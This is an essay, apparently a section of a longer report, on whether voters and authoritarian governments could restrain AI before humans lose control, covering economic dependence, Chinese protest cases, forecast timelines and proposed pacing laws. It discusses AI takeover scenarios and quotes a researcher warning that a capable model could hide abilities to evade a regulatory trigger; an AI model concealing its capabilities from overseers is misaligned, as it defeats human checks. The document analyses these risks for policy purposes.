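The banking crisis of 2008 was a hard test of this because many voters were furious with the banks. On September 29, the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue by 228 votes to 205, and share prices fell by almost 9% that day. Four days later, the House approved a revised plan by 263 votes to 171. The banks were still unpopular, but legislators had seen what a banking collapse might do to other people's savings and jobs.

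The economy's dependence on the banks protected them from failure but not from regulation. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which imposed stricter rules on large banks and created an agency to protect their customers. The government also gained power over companies that needed its money. In 2009 the Obama administration forced out the chief executive of General Motors as a condition of further aid. If a large AI company needed a rescue, officials could demand safety measures, though they would have little leverage over a profitable one.

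Voters will also sometimes accept a very expensive halt. In spring 2020 governments closed much of the economy to slow the spread of COVID-19, and US output fell by about 8% in a single quarter. Large majorities of Americans supported the closures at first. But people could see the danger in crowded hospitals, Congress replaced much of the lost income, and most people expected the closures to be short. If the government halted AI because it might escape human control in a few years, people would not see the danger in the same way or expect a quick end to the halt. The government could still compensate them for lost income, but that would be difficult if it relied on AI for its revenue.

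### How dependent is the United States already?

The American economy already depends heavily on building AI. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the economy in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. This suggests that a sudden stop to data centre construction could cause a recession. Even so, the economy could still have grown without AI, because the category includes ordinary computers and software, and some of the money and electricity would have gone to other businesses. The figure also doesn't measure how much people depend on using AI, and a country would find it harder to replace a technology its hospitals rely on than to replace a construction boom with other investment.

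Many voters have savings at stake too. Gallup found in 2025 that 62% of Americans owned shares, often through retirement accounts. Losses like those that followed the 2026 midterms could make people wary of candidates who want to restrict AI. But ownership is very unequal, and someone with $3,000 in a retirement fund may worry more about her job than about her shares.

Workers' share of US income has reached a record low. International Business Times reported that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which could make 2026 the first year below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues give a figure of around 60% for most of the past century, but they use a different measure, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how far the share has fallen. The share had been declining for decades before ChatGPT, so the record low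 doesn't show that AI is responsible. Employers still spend trillions of dollars a year on workers, who are far from losing their bargaining power.

Some local governments depend on data centres for much of their revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia has the world's largest concentration of them, and they provide more than a third of its general revenue. If they closed, the county would have to raise other taxes or cut services. Despite this dependence, in March 2025 its board ended the automatic right to build data centres in certain areas and required companies to seek its approval. Loudoun is exceptional, though, and many places collect less from data centres because they offer them tax breaks.

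The evidence on government use of AI is weaker. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses for 2024, over twice as many as the year before. The count gives a tool that summarises emails the same weight as one that helps decide who gets benefits, and it doesn't show whether staff could manage without either. The time an agency needs to stop using a system would be a better measure of dependence. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, he gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase them out, even though rival companies sold similar models.

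The United States is not near the last rows of the table on any of these figures. They show that a halt would already hurt, especially in the places and funds that have invested most in AI, but they don't show that voters can no longer order one.

### Would all of humanity lose power, or only most people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose out economically. Even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the companies and could have AI systems invest for them. Governments could also tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. He thinks it more likely that a few owners, executives and officials would end up with power than that humans would lose it altogether. He sees little reason why these people would let AI systems displace them too, as long as the systems followed instructions.

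Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, for example, but the king has little say over how much it collects or how the money is spent. Another participant objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament fought a civil war against one and beheaded him, and a later king lost his throne. The history of the monarchy may therefore be a better guide to a violent takeover than to a gradual one.

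This disagreement matters a great deal for humanity's future but less for elections. If a few hundred people controlled the AI systems that ran the economy and the army, most voters would have lost their influence whether or not those few hundred kept theirs.

The economist Tyler Cowen is also unconvinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control, and points out that any one person already has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against them. People are mostly safe because that rarely happens. He expects many competing AI systems to check one another, and doubts that American and Chinese systems would collude. But the argument from Kulveit and colleagues works even without collusion, as long as each company and government separately finds that it needs people less. Cowen's point about competition is a better answer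 to the fear that one company or AI system would end up in charge.

### Do votes depend on being useful?

People don't have to be economically useful to have political power. Retired people mostly don't work and receive more from the government than they pay in, yet American politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Their power comes from their numbers, their habit of voting, and laws that give everyone an equal vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses giving AI systems a form of legal identity, similarly argues that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules.

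The example of retirees is the best objection to the claim that citizens would lose their bargaining power, but the comparison is imperfect. Most retirees paid taxes for decades and have children who still do, and the state they live in needs a working population. A government that relied on AI companies for its income could find it easier to delay elections or ignore a court, because fewer of the people it depended on would object. Whether it would try probably depends on how strong its institutions were before it became dependent.

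Job losses could also make voters more hostile to AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating the public as passive, when new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects that many of the people AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. But he also thinks people who live off the AI industry could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend it.

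Dependence therefore divides voters as well as discouraging them. A laid-off accountant may gain from a halt that costs the average household $14,400, because her old employer would need her back. How many people are on each side depends on who receives the money from AI. If the profits go to a few shareholders, millions of displaced workers will have little to lose by voting against the industry. If the government shares the profits through a generous monthly payment, the payment will protect these workers from poverty but may also make many of them less willing to vote for a halt.

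AI might also strengthen citizens. A voter could ask an assistant how a 900-page bill would affect her rent, or have it compare her senator's votes with his promises. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to argue for people's interests in debates too fast for them to follow. These tools would help most where citizens now lack the time and expertise that companies can buy. But companies and governments would have them too, probably in more capable versions. Most people would also get their delegate from an AI company, and they might want it to argue against that same company.

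## Does public opinion limit AI policy where there are no free elections?

Public opinion limits some AI policy in China, although the Communist Party decides which complaints to answer. Anger over food delivery apps contributed to binding rules on algorithms within about 18 months, which is quick by American or European standards. But the complaints that got results were about pay, jobs and traffic. Nobody has shown that the Chinese public ever made its government slow the development of more capable models.

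### Why an unelected government might listen

In China, superiors rather than voters decide officials' careers, and protests in an official's area count against that official's promotion. County leaders therefore have a reason to settle grievances before people protest. National leaders' larger fear is that local protests will join up and threaten the Party.

Leaders also need to know which policies people hate, but they can't easily tell without free elections or a free press, and local officials often hide bad news from them. Some researchers think the government tolerates small protests partly because they reveal who is unhappy and why.

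Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested these motives on 2,103 county governments. They posed as an unemployed man on each county's web forum and asked for help getting Dibao, a welfare payment for poor households. They added an extra sentence to the request in some counties, chosen at random.

| What the man added | Counties that replied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
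| He and others in the same situation might act together | 42% |
| He would report the problem to higher officials | 40% |
| He was a loyal, long-standing Party member | 36% |

The effect of Party membership could be due to chance. The hint of collective action also made counties more likely to reply publicly, so both fear of protest and fear of superiors seem to matter. But the man asked only for help with his own welfare claim, and a written reply takes a county little effort. The experiment can't show whether similar pressure would change a national policy on AI.

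### What the censors delete

Censorship follows a similar pattern, according to *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013). The researchers downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could reach them, and later checked which had disappeared. Posts that attacked the government were no more likely to disappear than others. Censors mainly removed posts about events that might bring crowds together, even when the posts supported the government.

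Chinese censors may be less tolerant of criticism than the uncensored posts suggest. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* points out that many of those posts dated from periods when the government was asking for criticism of its proposals, so censors had a reason to leave them up. *Dilemma of Criticism* accepts that collective action matters but argues that it can't explain every censorship decision. Around the Party's 2017 congress, for example, the messaging app WeChat blocked criticism of leaders and even general speculation about them.

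Applying this pattern to AI is an inference, but if it holds, a taxi driver can write that driverless cars are ruining him but can't ask other drivers to meet him outside city hall. The government learns of the complaint, but drivers can't easily find out how many of them share it.

### Chemical plants, modified rice and lockdowns

Chinese protesters have won most quickly against single local projects. In 2007 the city of Xiamen planned a factory to make paraxylene, a chemical used in polyester. More than 100 members of a national advisory body objected in March, and residents spread warnings by text message. The city suspended the project on May 30, and thousands of people marched anyway two days later. The factory was built in nearby Zhangzhou instead, where it had explosions in 2013 and 2015.

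In July 2013 officials in Jiangmen, China, cancelled a $6 billion uranium processing plant the day after a street protest. In 2016 the city of Lianyungang suspended its bid to host a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant after several days of protests. Local leaders could give in to protesters on these projects without contradicting national policy, and China kept building reactors and chemical plants elsewhere.

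Opposition to GM food affected national policy in China. The agriculture ministry certified two kinds of GM rice as safe in 2009, but after a public outcry it did not let farmers grow them commercially. In a survey published by Kai Cui and Sharon Shoemaker in 2018, 47% of respondents had a negative view of GM food and 12% a positive one. As in Europe, officials could keep the crops out by withholding permission. Officials also worried about depending on foreign seed companies, which may have mattered as much as public opinion. In late 2023 the ministry licensed companies to sell GM maize and soybean seed, but not rice.

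The best-known reversal is the end of zero-COVID, the policy of stopping every outbreak with lockdowns and mass testing. On November 24, 2022, a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. On December 7 the government dropped most of its restrictions.

| Case | Pressure | Response | Lag |
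|---|---|---|---|
| Xiamen chemical plant | March 2007 | Suspended in May, relocation agreed in December | 2 to 9 months |
| Jiangmen uranium plant | July 12, 2013 | Cancelled July 13 | 1 day |
| Lianyungang nuclear plant | August 6, 2016 | Suspended August 10 | 4 days |
| GM rice | From 2009 | Approval withheld | No clear date |
| Zero-COVID | Shanghai lockdown, spring 2022; protests, November 2022 | Mostly ended December 7 | About 8 months from the lockdown, under 2 weeks from the protests |

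The protests were probably not the main reason zero-COVID ended. The government began loosening the rules on November 11, before the fire. The Omicron variant was spreading too fast to contain, and local governments were running short of money for tests. The protests more plausibly affected the timing, and a sudden exit was dangerous because many old people had not had enough vaccine doses. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 1.9 million more people over 30 died in the two months after the policy ended than normally would have.

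### Delivery workers and their algorithms

China was the first country to bring in detailed, binding rules on AI, in 2021 and 2022, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024). *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) traces how public anger influenced one part of those rules. Meituan and Ele.me controlled almost the whole food delivery market, and in September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how their algorithms gave couriers so little time that they ran red lights to avoid fines.

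The companies responded within a day. Meituan gave couriers eight more minutes, and Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer, which many people saw as passing the problem to customers. In July 2021 seven government bodies told platforms to stop setting delivery times with the "strictest algorithm". A month later the internet regulator published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which included a provision on couriers. The final version took effect on March 1, 2022, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). China Briefing's *China’s Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1* reports that the rules cover workers' pay, hours and rest.

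The lag was about ten months to the first instructions and 18 months to a binding rule. The rule had some effect, since both companies told the regulator that they had lengthened delivery times, and an employee at one told the researchers that changing the algorithms had been a top engineering priority.

The government's own interests helped, though. In late 2020 it was already attacking its largest technology companies, which it thought had become too powerful. A few years earlier, censors might have suppressed the *Renwu* article. When couriers tried to organise strikes, police detained them. Sheehan and Du think the government usually responds this way, arresting the organisers and then dealing with what made people angry.

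The rules didn't resolve the problem, and in April 2026 the Party and the cabinet used new guidelines to ask platforms to make their algorithms more transparent and to consult trade unions about pay and task times, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026). China allows only official unions, so couriers still can't choose who bargains for them.

### Driverless taxis

Baidu, a Chinese technology company, launched its driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan in August 2022. By mid-2024 it had more than 500 cars there. That June, a local taxi company asked the city to restrict them, complaining that four of its 159 taxis had stopped operating since April, according to Digital Watch's *Driverless taxis gain traction in Wuhan amid controversy and competition*. The provincial government was already answering complaints online. When someone asked what the point of getting a driving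 licence had been, it replied that driverless cars couldn't replace drivers in the short term, NBC New York reported.

Chinese regulators stopped approving new robotaxis in late 2024 to calm the public and started again in early 2025, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). They imposed a second freeze after more than 100 Apollo Go cars stalled on Wuhan's streets on March 31, 2026. Companies couldn't add cars or enter new cities, but most existing services kept running. The stalled cars gave regulators good reason to act even without public complaints about jobs, so the 2024 freeze is better evidence of public influence.

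Neither freeze lasted long. Permits had resumed by July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026), and by October Xpeng had permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou (China Economic Review, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*, 2026). The government also announced mandatory safety standards for self-driving systems, which take effect in July 2027 (People's Daily Online, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). Complaints delayed the rollout by months and may have made it safer, but they didn't stop it.

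### Jobs

Chinese courts and arbitration panels have sided with several workers who lost their jobs to AI. A Hangzhou company replaced a quality supervisor with AI, offered him another job that cut his pay from 25,000 yuan a month to 15,000, and fired him when he refused. A court ruled in April 2026 that the dismissal was illegal, and the authorities marked the ruling as a model for other courts, according to The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026). A Beijing arbitration panel had earlier backed a map data collector whose whole department had lost its work to AI.

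Matt Sheehan told the newspaper that the government is "very attentive" to what people say online and feels it has to respond. Jobs are one source of pressure, since nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 couldn't find work in June. But the court rulings for workers displaced by AI help only those who sue, and the amounts are small. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that a designer in Guangzhou won an extra 35,000 yuan, about $5,200. In the same article, Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour, said the state has neither the capacity nor much interest in enforcing its own labour laws rigorously.

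The government, however, is promoting AI adoption. In August 2025 it set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027. The courts have made it more expensive to fire some workers, but no court has ordered a company to stop using AI.

### Do Chinese people like AI more?

In surveys, Chinese people are much more positive about AI than Americans. The polling company Ipsos found in 2024 that 83% of its Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Its Chinese sample was more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole, and such people may have more to gain from AI.

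People may also hide their opinions. Erin Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments to measure this in a 2024 study. In a list experiment, some respondents see a few harmless statements, others see the same list plus a sensitive one, and everyone says only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing any individual's opinion. Around 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50% and 70%.

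People probably answer questions about AI more honestly than questions about the Party, because AI is less dangerous to discuss. But even honest answers depend on what censors have let people read about AI's failures. Censorship probably doesn't explain the whole gap with the West, because 80% of Ipsos's respondents in Indonesia, which holds competitive elections, were also positive about AI. Many people in fast-growing economies may associate new technology with better lives.

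### The United Arab Emirates

About nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who can't vote and usually need a job or a sponsor to stay. Citizens have little formal power either. They elect half of an advisory council, and the rulers choose which of them may vote. The country appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and is building a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies.

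Protest is very risky in the United Arab Emirates. In July 2024 a court there sentenced 57 Bangladeshis to prison, three of them for life, for protesting against Bangladesh's government. The UAE's president pardoned them six weeks later. Gasgoo reported in November 2025 that Apollo Go was expanding its driverless fleet in Abu Dhabi. A foreign taxi driver who objected could lose his visa along with his job.

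Foreigners can put some pressure on the Emirati government by leaving, since the economy needs them. A surgeon can apply more of this pressure than a driver whom AI is about to replace. The US government probably has more influence over Emirati AI than most residents do, because the campus needs American chips and Washington decides whether to license their export.

### Would they act faster once convinced?

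China can make rules quickly. It published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT. The EU's rules for similar models took effect two years later. If China's leaders decided that frontier AI was too dangerous, they could probably stop the main developers within days. In November 2020, its regulators halted the share listing of Ant, a huge financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin.

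But democracies can also act quickly when a regulator already has the power to. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after some entered construction zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). China's speed advantage is greatest when a government needs new powers, because Chinese leaders don't have to win over a second chamber, a court or an opposition party.

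That speed is useful only if the leaders are convinced in time, and an official who answers complaints to protect his career may hide an accident from them for the same reason. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. After the robotaxi failure in 2026, a Wuhan official promised to publish the findings, but five months later Apollo Go still hadn't disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Fast decisions are also easy to reverse, and no voter or court could stop the leaders from lifting a halt if they began to fear falling behind the United States.

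### Using AI to avoid the pressure

AI can help a government prevent protests it fears. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou misused the COVID health app to mark more than 1,300 people as infection risks, which restricted their movement. Many had been planning to protest over frozen bank deposits. The officials did this without AI, and a public outcry led to punishment for five officials. Facial recognition cameras could identify organisers far less conspicuously.

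*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that places which had bought more later had less unrest. Censorship is becoming easier too. When King and colleagues studied Chinese censorship, people still read most posts themselves before deleting them. A language model can read every post and recognise the puns that Chinese users rely on to get past banned words.

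AI could also replace the information that leaders now get from complaints and small protests. A government could analyse private messages to find out what people dislike, then fix the problem before anyone marched. It could also use the analysis to find the people most likely to march. The analysis becomes less reliable once people know that the state reads their messages, because they will stop writing what they think.

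Monitoring could even make it less useful to complain to a higher official. If Beijing could watch its county governments directly, it would have less need for citizens to report on them. This is still an inference, since Beraja and colleagues measured unrest, not how governments treat complaints. Researchers could test it by repeating the county experiment in places with many cameras and places with few, though they would now find it much harder to get permission.

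## Could voters act before control is lost?

Voters probably have enough time to act if loss of control is decades away. If it is only two or three years away, Americans would vote in at most one national election first, and the winners would have less than a year to change anything. Voters would then depend on powers that officials already hold or that Congress creates soon. The head of Anthropic proposed several such powers in November 2026, but Congress hasn't created any of them.

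### Forecasts and election dates

Experts' estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive differ by about twenty years. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher that could set its own research questions by March 2028. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia.

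The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records.

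| Forecast or goal | Date | US national elections before then | Elections elsewhere before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None | French president, spring 2027 |
| Christiano's period of high takeover risk | Up to November 2029 | President and Congress, November 2028 | Also Australia by 2028, the European Parliament and UK in 2029 |
| AI beats top professionals (superforecasters) | 2047 | 10 for the House, 5 for president | At least 4 in the UK |
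| AI beats top professionals (experts) | 2050 | 11 for the House, 6 for president | At least 4 in the UK |

None of these dates is a forecast of the point of no return. OpenAI's date is a target, and an automated researcher could still be under human control. The panel's milestone is also very demanding, since AI could take over AI research long before it beats the best lawyers and therapists. The panel answered in April and May, before the summer's break-ins and before OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern".

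Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, voters have more time, because hospitals and courts take years to adopt new technology. But an AI company can immediately use a new model to help build the next one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. Some academics are more dismissive, including Noah Giansiracusa, who told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon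 start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't see the cause for concern.

At California's pace of about two and a half years from a change in public opinion to binding rules, opinion had to change by September 2025 to produce rules by March 2028, OpenAI's target date. It has to change by May 2027 to produce them by November 2029, when Christiano's three years end. Opinion changed in 2023, so the delay is now in Congress. Even rules in the next Congress's first defence bill would probably not bind developers until around the end of 2028, after OpenAI's date and less than a year before Christiano's.

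A presidential campaign can influence policy before anyone votes. According to *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026), the first Democratic primary debate will be in June 2027, with four more that year. Candidates could commit to AI rules well before March 2028, and members of Congress might follow them. But Trump can veto any bill Congress passes until January 2029.

### What voters could do at each stage

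*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes a company that automates its own research. A whistleblower reveals that the company's newest model is probably misaligned, and the public is furious. But a small committee of executives and officials decides whether to go back to an older model. In one ending, the committee keeps the new model and people lose control permanently. Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower loss of control, in which people first come to depend on AI. Together, the scenarios suggest four phases.

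| Phase | Where it appears | What still works | What fails, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before dangerous capability | Early *AI 2027* | Elections, new laws, ballot measures, data centre permits | Any of these can fail for lack of interest, because few people vote on a danger they haven't seen |
| Deployment is easy to reverse | The committee's decision in *AI 2027* | Regulators' existing powers, courts, pressure on companies | Elections and new laws may take longer than the phase lasts |
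| Deep dependence | *Gradual Disempowerment* | Elections, taxes, rules for new models | Switching AI off costs too much, and permits come too late for data centres already running |
| After control is lost | One ending of *AI 2027*; the end of *Gradual Disempowerment* | Nothing | Officials can't enforce what voters choose, even if elections continue |

Different models can be in different phases at the same time. Companies can still withdraw the models they sell through their own services, as Anthropic did for 18 days in June 2026, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Companies can also shelve an unreleased model without taking anything away from customers. Allen reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released. The period before release is about the best time for the public to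 object to a model, but the public knows very little about these internal models.

A fast takeover might also come before the economy depended heavily on AI. Americans would get at least two national elections in which to react if deployment stayed easy to reverse for five years, but they might get none if that period lasted six months.

### Approving fast action in advance

To respond to a new danger, a democracy has to agree on a legal power and then use it. If passing the law takes 30 months and an official can act on it in two weeks, a country that starts after the danger appears needs more than 30 months to respond. Having the law in place beforehand shortens the response to two weeks.

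Regulators with standing powers can already act quickly. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash, without asking Congress. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have similar powers over AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wrote in June 2026 that governments should require testing of frontier models, as they do for cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and block or reverse the release of models that fail.

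The following month, AI company employees asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if it ever became necessary. More than 1,200 had signed the request within about a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blog Noahpinion supports this kind of preparation because it would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that nobody has settled what "pacing" AI means, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

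Amodei offered a more specific version on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His outline for a law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of frontier development. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter summary, that companies would have to assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, and that the government could block training as well as release. Parekh thinks this comes close to requiring a licence to train.

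A law can also contain a trigger, a condition that brings a rule into force automatically. Since 1970, US law has lengthened unemployment benefits in a state when unemployment there rises past set levels, so Congress doesn't have to vote during each recession. Amodei wants thresholds based on what a model can do. The government would block a model that crossed one unless its developer had made matching improvements in safety and security. But unemployment is much easier to measure than a model's abilities. One AI researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and such a model might hide the ability meant to set off the trigger.

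Citizens' assemblies could help set these thresholds. Ireland brought together 99 randomly chosen citizens, who spent five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 studying its constitutional ban on abortion. They recommended change, and in May 2018 two-thirds of voters chose to remove the ban. That eighteen-month process would be too slow in an emergency, but an assembly could decide beforehand how much risk justifies stopping a training run. That would give officials clearer instructions than polls do. But governments can ignore an assembly. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate assembly "without filter", and his government then dropped or weakened many of them.

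### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

Amodei's speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Governments already impose waits in other fields. Since 1976, US law has required companies to notify regulators of large mergers and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing them.

How much the wait slows a company depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose researchers work *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. They keep making progress with the old model during a wait of *w* days, so the wait costs them

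*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days

If a new model makes a company's researchers twice as fast, a 90-day wait before using it sets them back 45 days. If it makes them ten times as fast, the same wait sets them back 81 days. The rule therefore holds companies back most when AI speeds up research a lot, which is the case people fear. It would also limit a company to about four rounds a year of using models to build better models, however fast each model worked.

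Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow about 26 rounds. The Straits Times attributes the difference between this wait and Amodei's own recommendation to competing pressures from safety and investors. A company might also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, so that no new model counts as much more capable.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that Amodei's plan is too weak because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the US lead over China. He would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about how many years are needed, a waiting period would mainly provide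 time for elections and negotiations.

### Capture, abuse and outdated rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but makers of small custom models can't. But Parekh notes that the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would avoid those costs. The exemption does leave a gap, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

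The charge of capture is more convincing when applied to writing the details of regulation. In *The Clause That Can't Fire*, Herbst (2026) relays reporting by Axios and Decrypt that AI executives have been planning for a political revolt after a disaster and hurrying to educate members of Congress. The executives reportedly think no regulation can pass now, but want to shape the rules that leaders will turn to after a disaster. However, Amodei wants federal law to let states go further in most areas, which would be an odd request if he were trying to lock in weak rules.

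A president could also abuse the power to stop a training run, for instance to punish a company that had criticised him. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. American experience with emergency powers gives some reason to worry. In 1976 Congress gave itself the power to end a national emergency by a majority vote in both chambers, but after a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 such a resolution also needed the president's signature. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

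An emergency power over AI would be safer if it expired unless Congress voted to renew it. Expiry dates also force legislators to revisit thresholds that technology has overtaken. But they don't guarantee restraint, since Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary surveillance powers permanent in 2006. They can also end rules that people still want, as happened when Congress didn't renew the 1994 assault weapons ban and it lapsed after ten years. An AI safety law could lapse the same way, so it would make sense to put expiry dates on emergency orders and make the basic testing duties permanent.

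### Can opinion work before a law does?

Companies may change their behavior because they expect a law. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei first called for slower development on September 12 and that the four largest AI developers had endorsed the idea within nine hours. Parekh reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed training its next one by at least six weeks.

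Voters may have had little to do with this. Amodei said Anthropic delayed training to hold itself to a higher standard of safety, and employees at both companies were pressing for caution. The timing, just before and after an election in which AI was a prominent issue, is consistent with the companies responding to public opinion but doesn't show that they did.

Research on pollution gives better evidence that companies respond to laws they expect. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that toxic emissions fell faster in US states where more people belonged to environmental groups, and where companies therefore had more reason to fear new laws. In their model, companies do just enough to keep people from demanding a law. But voluntary promises can also achieve nothing. Also in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that chemical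 companies in a voluntary programme called Responsible Care improved more slowly than companies outside it.

People may speed up an activity if they expect a law to restrict it. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that landowners in North Carolina cut their trees earlier if endangered woodpeckers lived nearby, apparently because the birds' arrival would have restricted logging. Similarly, an AI company that expected a licensing law in 2028 could rush to finish a large training run in 2027.

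Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, though investors might be expected to punish a company that slows down. The shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery, and one morning's trading is weak evidence. Expected regulation can lower share prices, and it was part of the reason they fell after the midterms. Investors could then make it harder for companies to raise money for new data centres, long before Congress passes a law.

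According to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks argued in September that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. Companies' recent delays support his argument, but each company still risks losing customers to rivals that don't wait. Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Companies also have less reason to continue such steps if they stop expecting a law. Trump's veto is an obstacle to a federal law until 2029, so state legislatures may be a more credible threat than Congress.
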